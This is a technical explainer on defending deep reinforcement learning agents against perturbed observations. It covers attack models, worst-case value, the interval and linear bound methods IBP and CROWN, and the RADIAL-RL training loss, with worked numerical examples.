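# Training reinforcement learning agents on certified lower bounds of value and return

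## What is being bounded, and against what

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and neural networks can react sharply to changes in their input that a person would not notice. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that an agent that wins the Atari game Pong by 21 points loses by 21 when an attacker can change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. One family of defences computes guaranteed limits on how far the network's outputs can move under any such change, and trains the agent on the most pessimistic outputs within those limits. How much protection this gives depends on which quantity the limits apply to, because a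 guarantee about a network's output at one moment is much weaker than a guarantee about the score at the end of the game.

### States, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The agent then receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Theoretical work mostly uses the discounted return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

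Two functions measure how good a situation is, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both obey a Bellman equation, which ties the value now to the value one step later:

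$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

The agent does not know these functions at the outset. It has to estimate them from experience, and the estimates can be wrong.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy. The network takes in a state and outputs one estimate per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. For each stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$, training adjusts the weights to shrink the square of the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the difference between the prediction $Q(s,a)$ and the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The target also contains a network's prediction (a second network's, in the common Double-DQN variant), so an early mistake can feed into later targets. DQN suits tasks with a short list of actions, such as the joystick moves of an Atari game.

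Actor-critic methods keep two estimates: an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which predicts $V$. After $k$ steps the algorithm computes an advantage,

$$A_t=\left(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}\right)+\gamma^k V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t),$$

which is positive when events turned out better than the critic had predicted. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowers that of actions with a negative one, and moves the critic's predictions towards what happened. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a widely used version, adds a bonus for policies that stay random enough to explore.

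Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method with a brake on it. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A_t\right),$$

so once $\rho_t$ has moved by more than $\eta$ in the direction that the advantage favours, there is nothing more to gain, and a single batch of experience cannot drag the policy far. The actor may output the mean and spread of a Gaussian instead of a list of probabilities. This makes PPO a common choice for continuous control, such as the simulated walking robots of the MuJoCo physics engine.

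### The attack on observations

The attacks in question come after training, when the policy no longer changes. At every step the attacker takes the true state $s$ and shows the agent a doctored version $\tilde s=\nu(s)$ from the set

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)=\{\tilde s:\ \|\tilde s-s\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ applies separately at each step. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ norm, it limits the change to each individual pixel or sensor reading. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, based on the state it observes, while the reward and next state depend on the true $s$. Zhang and colleagues call this model the state-adversarial Markov decision process and illustrate it with a car whose GPS reading is wrong: the car steers by the wrong position, but the wall hasn't moved. Some work called "robust reinforcement learning" studies a different problem,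 in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities (as if friction or mass had changed) and the agent sees the true state.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the policy but cannot alter the environment, and distinguishes short-sighted attackers from the strongest one. A short-sighted attacker pushes the agent off its best action at each step without planning ahead. The strongest attacker may allow a good action if it leads towards a trap. The difference can be large, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows with attacks on agents controlling two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. An earlier strong attack left the agents with a positive reward less than a tenth of the normal figure. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning made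 them move backwards and collect a large negative reward.

That training works because finding the strongest attacker is itself a Markov decision process. If the agent's policy is held fixed as part of the environment and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, the optimal policy in this new problem is the strongest attacker. With neural networks, the search only approximates that optimum, so the agent's average reward under any actual attack is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on its worst-case average reward. Certified lower bounds limit the worst case from below.

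### Output, worst-case value and return

The easiest thing to bound is the output of a network at one state. For a Q-network and an observation $\tilde s$, the quantity of interest is

$$Q_L(\tilde s,a)=\min_{s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\tilde s)}Q(s,a),$$

the lowest output over all the true states that could lie behind the observation. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing such bounds exactly is NP-complete, so in practice one computes a looser number $Q_l\le Q_L$, for instance by passing intervals through the layers. Their method, CARRL, leaves training alone and has the running agent pick the action with the highest $Q_l$. The same machinery bounds the action probabilities of a policy network. If the lower bound for the preferred action exceeds the upper bound for every other action,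 no attacker within the budget can change the action at that step.

The worst-case value of a policy also counts the attacks still to come:

$$\underline{V}^\pi(s)=\min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s),$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on the observations that attacker $\nu$ supplies, now and at all later steps. (A Bellman equation with a minimum in it determines this value for a fixed policy.) It can lie very far from the natural value. In their 2020 paper Zhang and colleagues build an environment with three states and two actions in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, because an attacker who swaps the observed states makes every action wrong. A policy that tosses a coin in every state pays no heed to observations, so the attacker has no hold on it, and it is worth 50 from each state. Always taking the first action is just as immune, but it is worth 0 from one state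 and 100 from the other two. The example also serves in their proof that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every state at once.

An agent can have poor worst-case value even without a fragile network. In a gridworld from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the policy is an exact table rather than a neural network, yet an attacker who shifts the observed position by one cell still repeatedly drives the agent into a trap. Bounding a network's sensitivity cannot fix this, because the fault is in the route the agent takes. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction with two paths home, one of which runs past a bomb. Both earn the same reward when nobody interferes, but on the path by the bomb even a slight change of action can be ruinous.

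There is a theorem that links single-state outputs to worst-case value, and it is worth seeing how weak it is. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\max_s\left\{V^\pi(s)-\underline{V}^\pi(s)\right\}\le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,\max_{s}\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (identical action probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). At $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, the factor in front of the distance is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$. But no two values can differ by more than 200 $R_{\max}$ anyway. The theorem therefore has content only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about 1% in every state. For a deterministic policy, a single state in which the attacker can flip the action brings the distance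 to 1. The result is a reason to want stable actions, and hardly ever a usable guarantee.

Another quantity to bound is the return of a whole episode, which is what people report when they test an agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the RADIAL-RL training method, defines the worst-case reward as the lowest expected undiscounted total over all sequences of allowed perturbations. Single-state bounds can be used to bound this total by keeping every action they cannot rule out at each step, following every branch to the end, and taking the lowest total. The result is a lower bound if both the policy and the environment are deterministic, because the branches include everything an attacker could cause. However, if the bounds leave $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ steps, there are $m^n$ branches, so two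 possible actions at each of twenty steps already require more than a million runs.

An agent avoids this branching if every action it takes is certified, and Zhang and colleagues trained such an agent for Pong. They point out that its guarantee on total reward still covers only the starting conditions they tested, because nobody can enumerate all the random starts. Continuous control is harder still, because the bounds can limit how much an action changes, but deriving a limit on reward from that requires a model of the environment simple enough to analyse.

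### Why a bound on a Q-network does not bound the reward

Everett and colleagues state that by "Q-values" they mean a neural network's approximation, and they assume that training has converged to the optimal Q-function. Without that assumption, the guarantee applies only to the network's output. Suppose that a network predicts 10 for an action that will really earn 2, and that its output never falls below 9 within the budget. Then 9 is a valid certified lower bound on the output, but it is more than four times what the agent will get. Whether the network's outputs match the returns in the game has to be tested empirically. Everett and colleagues also certify how far CARRL's action can fall short of the best one, but this certificate too only limits the difference between two outputs of the network.

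Even a perfect Q-network would not account for later attacks, because the optimal Q-function assumes that the agent acts optimally on clean observations from the next step onward. Liang and colleagues object to single-step bounds for the same reason, because an action that looks safe now can lead to states in which the policy is extremely vulnerable. They train a worst-case critic, a network that predicts the worst-case value. The critic accounts for later attacks, but its output is still a prediction rather than a certified bound. In their experiments, the critic's values follow the trend of the reward under the strongest attack they had, but on a different scale because training normalises the rewards.

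The bounds can still be useful for training. A training objective only has to push the weights in a good direction, and a pessimistic prediction can do that even if it isn't a true lower bound on the reward. But a high certified value at the end of training is no substitute for measuring the return under attack.

### Two alternatives, and the word "certified"

Some methods penalise changes of action instead of training on pessimistic values. SA-DQN and SA-PPO, both from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, add a penalty term to the ordinary loss. SA-DQN penalises any other action whose value could exceed the preferred action's within the perturbation budget, and SA-PPO penalises the largest possible shift in the action distribution. The term can be computed from certified bounds, but it measures how much the action changes rather than the resulting loss of reward.

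Other methods train the agent against a learned attacker. ATLA, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training the agent and training the attacker. PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD, a more efficient attacker by Sun and colleagues that learns which direction to push the policy and leaves a separate optimiser to compute the perturbation. A learned attacker plans ahead, but according to Liang and colleagues it doubles the computation and experience that training needs, and a suboptimal attacker makes the agent look safer than it is.

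Researchers on image classifiers often call training with verified bounds a "certified defense". Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term for RADIAL-RL. They consider it misleading because such a defence cannot provide any certificates on unseen data, and they warn that such terms can sound very convincing to non-experts who don't know the methods' limits. The objection applies less to the earlier version of CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) present as an "add-on certified defense" in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That system recomputes its bounds at every observation the agent receives, including those that never came up in training, although what it certifies is still a network's output. A training method computes bounds for the states in its training batches, so the finished agent has no certificate at a new state until someone runs the bound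 computation again.

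## Computing bounds that a training loss can use

Training requires computing bounds millions of times, along with how each bound would change if the weights changed. Convex relaxations are fast enough for this because they use a simpler, larger set in place of the exact set of outputs that an attacker could cause. The larger set contains the exact one, so its limits hold for every allowed perturbation.

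### Passing intervals through the layers

The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed into a practical training method. IBP keeps two numbers for every neuron, a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. At the input these are $s-\epsilon$ and $s+\epsilon$ in each coordinate. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, it is easiest to work with the midpoint $m=(u+l)/2$ and the half-width $d=(u-l)/2$:

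$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad d'=|W|\,d,\qquad l'=m'-d',\qquad u'=m'+d'.$$

The absolute value is there because the lowest output pairs each positive weight with the low end of its input and each negative weight with the high end. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the limits pass straight through:

$$l'=\max(l,0),\qquad u'=\max(u,0).$$

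With IBP, each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, and the whole computation takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed training on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training, which uses gradient steps to search for a damaging input, took 8.5 seconds, and an earlier convex relaxation took two minutes.

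A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show where IBP goes wrong. Let the state be a single number $s=0.5$ with a budget of $\epsilon=0.1$, and let

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2s),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s),\quad Q(A)=h_1+2h_2,\quad Q(B)=h_1+0.5.$$

The input lies in $[0.4,0.6]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0.8,1.2]$ and $h_2$ in $[0.4,0.6]$. IBP then puts $Q(A)$ in $[1.6,2.4]$ and $Q(B)$ in $[1.3,1.7]$. These intervals overlap, so they don't rule out a switch from A to B, even though no switch is possible. Over this range $Q(A)=2s+2(1-s)$, which is exactly 2 for every input, and $Q(B)$ never exceeds 1.7. The lower bound of 1.6 combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $s=0.4$, with the lowest $h_2$, which requires $s=0.6$, because IBP does not account for both neurons depending on the same input.

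The bounds are nevertheless easy to train on. Their formulas contain only multiplications, additions, absolute values and maxima, so the software that differentiates the network's output with respect to its weights can also differentiate the bounds, except at isolated kinks like those the ReLU already has. If training raises the first weight in the example from 2 to 2.1, the output $Q(A)$ at $s=0.5$ rises by 0.05, but its lower bound rises by only 0.04 because the interval's half-width grows by 0.01. The gradient of the bound therefore reflects both the improvement in the prediction and the widening of the interval.

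### Keeping track of the input

Bounding the difference between two actions' values directly removes some of the looseness. Gowal and colleagues merge the last linear layer with the comparison before applying any intervals. In the example this gives $Q(A)-Q(B)=2h_2-0.5$. The shared term $h_1$ cancels and the difference lies in $[0.3,0.7]$, so A provably wins. Separate intervals prove that A wins only for budgets below about 0.083, while bounding the difference proves it for every budget below 0.25, the budget at which an attacker can make B win.

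Merging helps only with the last layer. CROWN, a linear relaxation that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, set out and build on, keeps track of the input through every layer. It needs a linear description of each ReLU. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$ and both are positive, the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged. If both are negative, it outputs zero. The remaining case is an unstable neuron, with $l<0<u$, and there CROWN encloses the bent curve between two straight lines:

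$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The slope $\alpha$ is 1 if $u>|l|$ and 0 otherwise, whichever leaves the smaller gap.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To bound an output from below, it substitutes the lower line for each neuron that enters with a positive weight and the upper line for each neuron that enters with a negative one. The output now has a lower bound that is linear in the previous layer. The same substitution, layer by layer, carries the bound back to the input:

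$$Q(\tilde s,a)\ \ge\ g^\top\tilde s+k\ \ge\ g^\top s+k-\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|\qquad\text{for every }\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s),$$

where $g$ and $k$ collect all the weights, slopes and biases on the way. In the example with $\epsilon=0.1$, neither neuron is unstable, so the lines are exact. CROWN finds $Q(A)=2$ and $Q(A)-Q(B)=1.5-2s$, which again gives $[0.3,0.7]$.

With a budget of 0.6, both neurons become unstable and the two methods differ much more. IBP gives a range of 0 to 4.4 for $Q(A)$, while CROWN gives 2 to 2.2, which in this case is the exact range.

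CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than IBP's, but not always. For a ReLU neuron with $z$ between $-1$ and 2, CROWN's lower line has slope 1 and so allows an output of $-1$. IBP's lower limit is 0, the smallest value a ReLU can output.

### What the linear bounds cost

The two lines around a ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. The full method computes them by running the backward procedure from each hidden layer in turn, as if that layer were the last. For a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes about $Ln$ times as much computation as a forward pass.

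CROWN-IBP takes the bounds on the hidden layers from a quick IBP pass and runs the backward procedure only once, from the output. This backward run takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass per output. For a Q-network with four layers of 500 neurons and six actions, full CROWN takes an estimated 2,000 forward passes' worth of computation, while CROWN-IBP takes about six for the backward part and two for IBP. These estimates leave out constant factors and how well each computation suits a graphics card. The reduction in computation depends on the network having few outputs, which is the case in most reinforcement learning tasks.

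The auto_LiRPA library (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) computes the bounds for a given network, so researchers don't have to derive the lines by hand for each new architecture. Liang and colleagues use it for continuous control, combining an IBP pass with a backward linear pass to get tighter limits on the policy's output. For Atari, they use RADIAL-RL's bound computation, which is plain IBP.

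### From output bounds to reachable actions

A method that trains on worst-case value needs to know which actions an attacker could bring about. Computing the reachable action set $\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s)$ exactly is as hopeless as computing exact bounds, but output bounds give a superset of it. Suppose that the agent takes the action with the highest output and that, for every observation within the budget, the output for action $i$ stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The superset keeps every action whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound:

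$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{adv}(s)=\{\,i:\ u_i\ge\max_j l_j\,\}.$$

The set includes every action the agent could choose. If the agent would choose $i$ at some observation $\tilde s$, then $Q(\tilde s,i)\ge Q(\tilde s,j)$ for every other action $j$. Since $u_i\ge Q(\tilde s,i)$ and $Q(\tilde s,j)\ge l_j$, it follows that $u_i\ge l_j$ for every such $j$, so $i$ is in the set. Oikarinen and colleagues use this rule. The appendix by Liang and colleagues instead compares an action's upper bound with its own lower bound, presumably by mistake, because practically every action would pass that test.

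In the example with $\epsilon=0.1$, B's upper bound of 1.7 exceeds the highest lower bound, 1.6, so the superset from IBP is $\{A,B\}$, although the attacker can reach only A. Bounding the differences between Q-values removes this error. If the upper bound on $Q(i)-Q(j)$ is negative for some $j$, the attacker cannot reach $i$. Here $Q(B)-Q(A)$ is at most $-0.3$, so B is excluded.

Extra actions can lower the worst-case estimate but never raise it, because the estimate is a minimum over the set of actions. But if the bounds are so loose that they rule out no actions, the estimate corresponds to an attacker who chooses the agent's every move, and the agent learns nothing from training about which observations are dangerous.

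Continuous actions need a different construction. The usual policy network outputs the mean $\mu(s)$ of a Gaussian, and the trained agent plays the mean. IBP or CROWN bounds each coordinate of the mean, and the superset is the box

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{adv}(s)=[\,\underline\mu(s),\ \overline\mu(s)\,].$$

The box may contain combinations of joint movements that no single observation produces. It also bounds the agent's action only if the agent plays the mean. If the agent sampled from the Gaussian instead, any action could occur, even without an attacker, and the box would bound only the mean.

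### Bounds on probabilities and densities

Actor-critic methods train on the probability of the action taken, so they need bounds on probabilities. With discrete actions, the policy network produces a score $z_i$ for each action and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{z_j-z_i}}.$$

The second form shows that $\pi_i$ rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its lowest possible value therefore combines the lower bound of $z_i$ with the upper bounds of the others, and its highest value does the reverse:

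$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{u_j-l_i}}\ \le\ \pi_i\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{l_j-u_i}}.$$

If the outputs in the two-action example were scores, the probability of A without an attack would be 0.62. The separate intervals from IBP would place the probability under attack between 0.48 and 0.75. The formula needs only differences between scores, so it can use the tighter interval $[0.3,0.7]$ for $Q(A)-Q(B)$ directly, which narrows the range to between 0.57 and 0.67. The wider range includes probabilities below 0.5, even though A is always the more likely action.

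A Gaussian policy has a density in place of a probability. Oikarinen and colleagues keep the spread $\sigma_i$ of each of the $k$ action coordinates independent of the state, so that the attacker can move only the mean. The density of an action $a$ is then

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{-D/2}}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k}\,\prod_i\sigma_i},\qquad D=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(a_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The density is lowest when the mean is as far from $a$ as possible. Its lower bound therefore comes from substituting the largest $D$, which puts each coordinate of the mean at whichever end of its interval is farther from $a_i$. The upper bound comes from substituting the smallest $D$, which puts each coordinate at the point of its interval nearest $a_i$. A coordinate contributes zero to the smallest $D$ if $a_i$ lies inside its interval.

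Suppose that a policy's action for a robot's single joint has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, that an attacker can move the mean anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and that the agent took the action 1.2. The density of that action is 1.21 without an attack, and its bounds under attack are 0.65 and 1.76. Densities multiply across joints, so with six such joints the lower bound falls to about 2% of the unattacked density, even though no joint's mean moves by more than half its spread. Loose intervals for the mean therefore loosen the bounds on the density more than the bounds on the action, particularly late in training, when the spread is often small.

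### Why loose bounds can train good networks

IBP gives very wide intervals on an ordinary network, often too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues found that training on the bounds makes them tighter. They trained a small network on a toy problem and, as it learned, plotted the true set of reachable outputs beside the box from IBP. The box was far too large at first but fit the set closely by the end.

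They also checked larger networks with a slow, near-exact solver. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3 (pixels run from 0 to 1), IBP failed to verify 8.21% of the test images, and the solver failed on 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a budget of 2/255, IBP failed on 55.88% and the solver on 49.98%. IBP's results were close to the solver's on both datasets, but less so on CIFAR-10.

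The two-action network suggests how this happens. IBP is loose on $Q(A)$ because the contributions of $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary with $s$ but cancel. A network could produce the same constant value of 2 from a bias alone, with zero weights on both neurons, and IBP would then return exactly $[2,2]$. The half-width in each layer is $|W|d$, so training to raise the lower bound pushes the weights towards solutions that don't rely on cancellation.

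Networks trained this way are less accurate on unaltered images, because cancellation is often useful. Gowal and colleagues trained one on downscaled images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, for a budget of only 1/255. Its error on unaltered images was 84%, compared with 49% for the same network after ordinary training.

A network that has adapted to one kind of bound may get much worse results under another. In their 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP, then tried to verify the test images at a budget of 0.3 with two methods. IBP failed to verify 11% of the images, while CROWN, supposedly the tighter method, failed to verify 65%. Checking a trained agent with a different relaxation from the one used in training could give a similarly misleading result.

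According to Zhang and colleagues, training purely on IBP often diverges because the early bounds are very loose, so practitioners start with a budget near zero and raise it gradually. CROWN-IBP also helps. Its loss uses a weighted average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds, which is still a valid bound. The weight usually starts entirely on the CROWN-IBP bound and shifts to the IBP bound during training. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, this reduced the share of unverified images from 8.21% to 7.02%.

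### When tighter bounds train worse networks

Tighter bounds have often trained worse image classifiers, although they should train better ones if loose bounds force the network into a narrow class of solutions. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, using each one for both training and the final check. To measure tightness, they plotted the share of images verified at each budget on an ordinarily trained network and took the area under the curve. Besides the methods above, they tried hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP, and DeepZ, a linear relaxation with parallel lines around the ReLU.

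| Relaxation | Tightness | Images verified after training | Bound continuous in the weights? | Highly sensitive to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | Yes |

Here CROWN-IBP means the linear bound alone, without the gradual shift to IBP. No method with tighter bounds consistently beat IBP on the other three datasets either.

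The fault must lie in the search for good weights. With any given weights, a strictly tighter relaxation verifies at least the same images as a looser one, so its best possible result cannot be worse. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but trains a worse network, which shows how far real training is from the optimum. Jovanović and colleagues also cite a proof that networks verifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so good solutions exist even for the loosest method.

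They blame two properties of the tighter bounds, one of which is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, with $x$ anywhere in $[-1,1]$ and a single weight $w$, has a true minimum of 1 for every $w$ between $-1$ and 1. CROWN gives the correct bound of 1 as long as $w\le 0$. As soon as $w$ becomes positive, CROWN switches $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and the bound drops from 1 to $w$, which is close to zero just past the jump. A gradient computed at $w=0.2$ does not reflect the much better bound on the other side of the jump. In large networks the tighter bounds have many such jumps, while IBP bounds have none.

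The other property is sensitivity. The slope $u/(u-l)$ puts the weights into a denominator, and each further layer compounds the effect. If training shifts the first layer's weights by a small amount $\delta$, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly in $\delta$, while those of CROWN and DeepZ are ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the theoretical maximum degree of these polynomials is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

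The explanation fits the table, and the ranking held across different initialisations, learning rates and optimisers. It is harder to show that these two properties are the whole cause. Attempts to fix one of them usually made the other worse or loosened the bound, and none of the fixed relaxations beat IBP. Zhang and colleagues saw the weights stop growing during training with an older relaxation, and conjectured instead that linear relaxations over-regularise the network.

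A more direct test is to smooth the loss and see whether tight bounds then outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which provably removes the jumps and flattens sharp local optima. One of their two methods estimates the slope of this average without computing gradients and is very slow. The other averages the gradients at two perturbed copies of the network and only doubles the computation. On a small CIFAR-10 network with input perturbations of up to 2/255, the faster method raised the share of images verified from 53.2% to 54.9% when training with CROWN's bounds, compared with 45.4% for plain IBP.

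Even without smoothing, CROWN's 53.2% was well ahead of IBP in this setting. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from the final check, for which Balauca and colleagues used one strong verifier on every network. The size of the perturbation budget seems to matter too. At 8/255, a smaller network trained with IBP still beat every smoothed alternative in the same comparison. Similarly, in 2019 Zhang and colleagues kept the linear bound to the end of training only at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The paradox therefore looks strongest for large budgets. The success of the less compute-intensive smoothing method does not settle the cause, because averaging gradients is not guaranteed to recover the slope of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps.

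It is unclear how much of this carries over to reinforcement learning. A classifier's labels are fixed, but an agent's targets change with its predictions and its data change with its behaviour. The closest evidence is a small comparison on Atari games by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which RADIAL-RL did about as well with IBP as with CROWN-IBP.

IBP still scales better to large networks. CROWN's bounds were too computationally demanding for the largest classifier that Balauca and colleagues considered. When that classifier was trained with a method based on IBP, 63.2% of the CIFAR-10 images could be verified, more than for any smaller network trained with tight bounds. That method and its closest competitors shrink the IBP bounds during training until they are no longer guaranteed to hold, because smaller bounds restrict the network less. A separate verifier provides the proof after training.

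## Training on bounds of Q-values and action probabilities: RADIAL-RL

The most direct way to train on such bounds is to keep an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and add a term to its loss. RADIAL-RL, whose name is short for "robust adversarial loss", does this for DQN, A3C and PPO. All three versions minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

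where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}$ is the algorithm's ordinary loss on clean observations and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ comes from the bounds. With $\kappa=1$ this is ordinary training. Oikarinen and colleagues used 0.8 for DQN, 0.8 or 0.9 for A3C and 0.5 for PPO, so the adversarial loss had anywhere from a ninth of the ordinary loss's weight to the same weight.

RADIAL-RL has two forms of adversarial loss. The overlap loss penalises the network when the output intervals of a good action and a worse one overlap. The upper-bound loss replaces the ordinary loss with an upper bound on its value under any allowed perturbation. DQN and A3C can use either, while RADIAL-PPO uses only the upper-bound loss.

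### Penalising overlap between actions

For each transition that a DQN agent has stored, the overlap loss compares the action $a$ that the agent took in state $s$ with every other action $y$. It uses the lower bound $l_a$ on the output for $a$ and the upper bound $u_y$ on the output for $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\mathrm{Ovl}(s,y)\right],$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)=\max\left(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\right),\qquad \mathrm{Ovl}(s,y)=\max\left(0,\;u_y-l_a+\tfrac12\,Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\right).$$

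$Q_{\text{diff}}$ is how much worse the network predicts $y$ to be than $a$ on the clean observation. It weights each pair of actions, because a switch between two almost equal actions does little harm. $u_y-l_a$ is positive when the intervals overlap, and then the bounds cannot rule out a switch. The remaining term is a safety margin of half the predicted gap.

In the two-action network with $s=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the predictions are $Q(A)=2$ and $Q(B)=1.5$, and the IBP intervals are $[1.6,2.4]$ and $[1.3,1.7]$. If the agent took A, $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.5 and the margin is 0.25. The overlap term is $1.7-1.6+0.25=0.35$, and the penalty is $0.5\times0.35=0.175$. If the network predicted 1.98 for B, with an interval of the same width, the overlap term would rise to 0.59 but the penalty would fall to about 0.012. An attacker could then switch the action easily, but the switch would lower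 the predicted Q-value by only 0.02.

Let $D$ be the distance from $Q(s,a)$ down to $l_a$ plus the distance from $Q(s,y)$ up to $u_y$. The overlap term equals $D-\tfrac12Q_{\text{diff}}$ whenever that is positive. With the margin, the penalty therefore disappears once $D$ is at most half the gap between the two predictions. In the example, $D$ is $0.4+0.2=0.6$ and would have to shrink to 0.25 for the penalty to disappear.

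Oikarinen and colleagues treat $Q_{\text{diff}}$ as a constant when they compute the gradient. In the example, the penalty is $g(0.6-g/2)$, where $g$ is the gap, and it rises with $g$ at the current gap of 0.5. If $Q_{\text{diff}}$ were not held constant, gradient descent could lower the penalty by making the two predictions more alike, even though this would make the agent easier to mislead. The penalty would fall to 0.12 at a gap of 0.25 and to zero at a gap of zero. With $Q_{\text{diff}}$ fixed, gradient descent can lower the penalty only by moving the predictions further apart or narrowing the intervals. The ordinary TD loss limits how far apart the predictions can move, because it ties $Q(s,a)$ to the target.

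The overlap loss must also be combined with the ordinary loss, because a network that gives every action the same value has no overlap penalty even though it has learned nothing about the game.

The penalty in the example comes only from loose bounds. With the direct bound on the difference, A leads by at least 0.3, more than the margin of 0.25, so the penalty would be zero. Because RADIAL-DQN compares separate intervals, it pushes the network towards weights for which IBP is tight, even in states where the agent was already safe.

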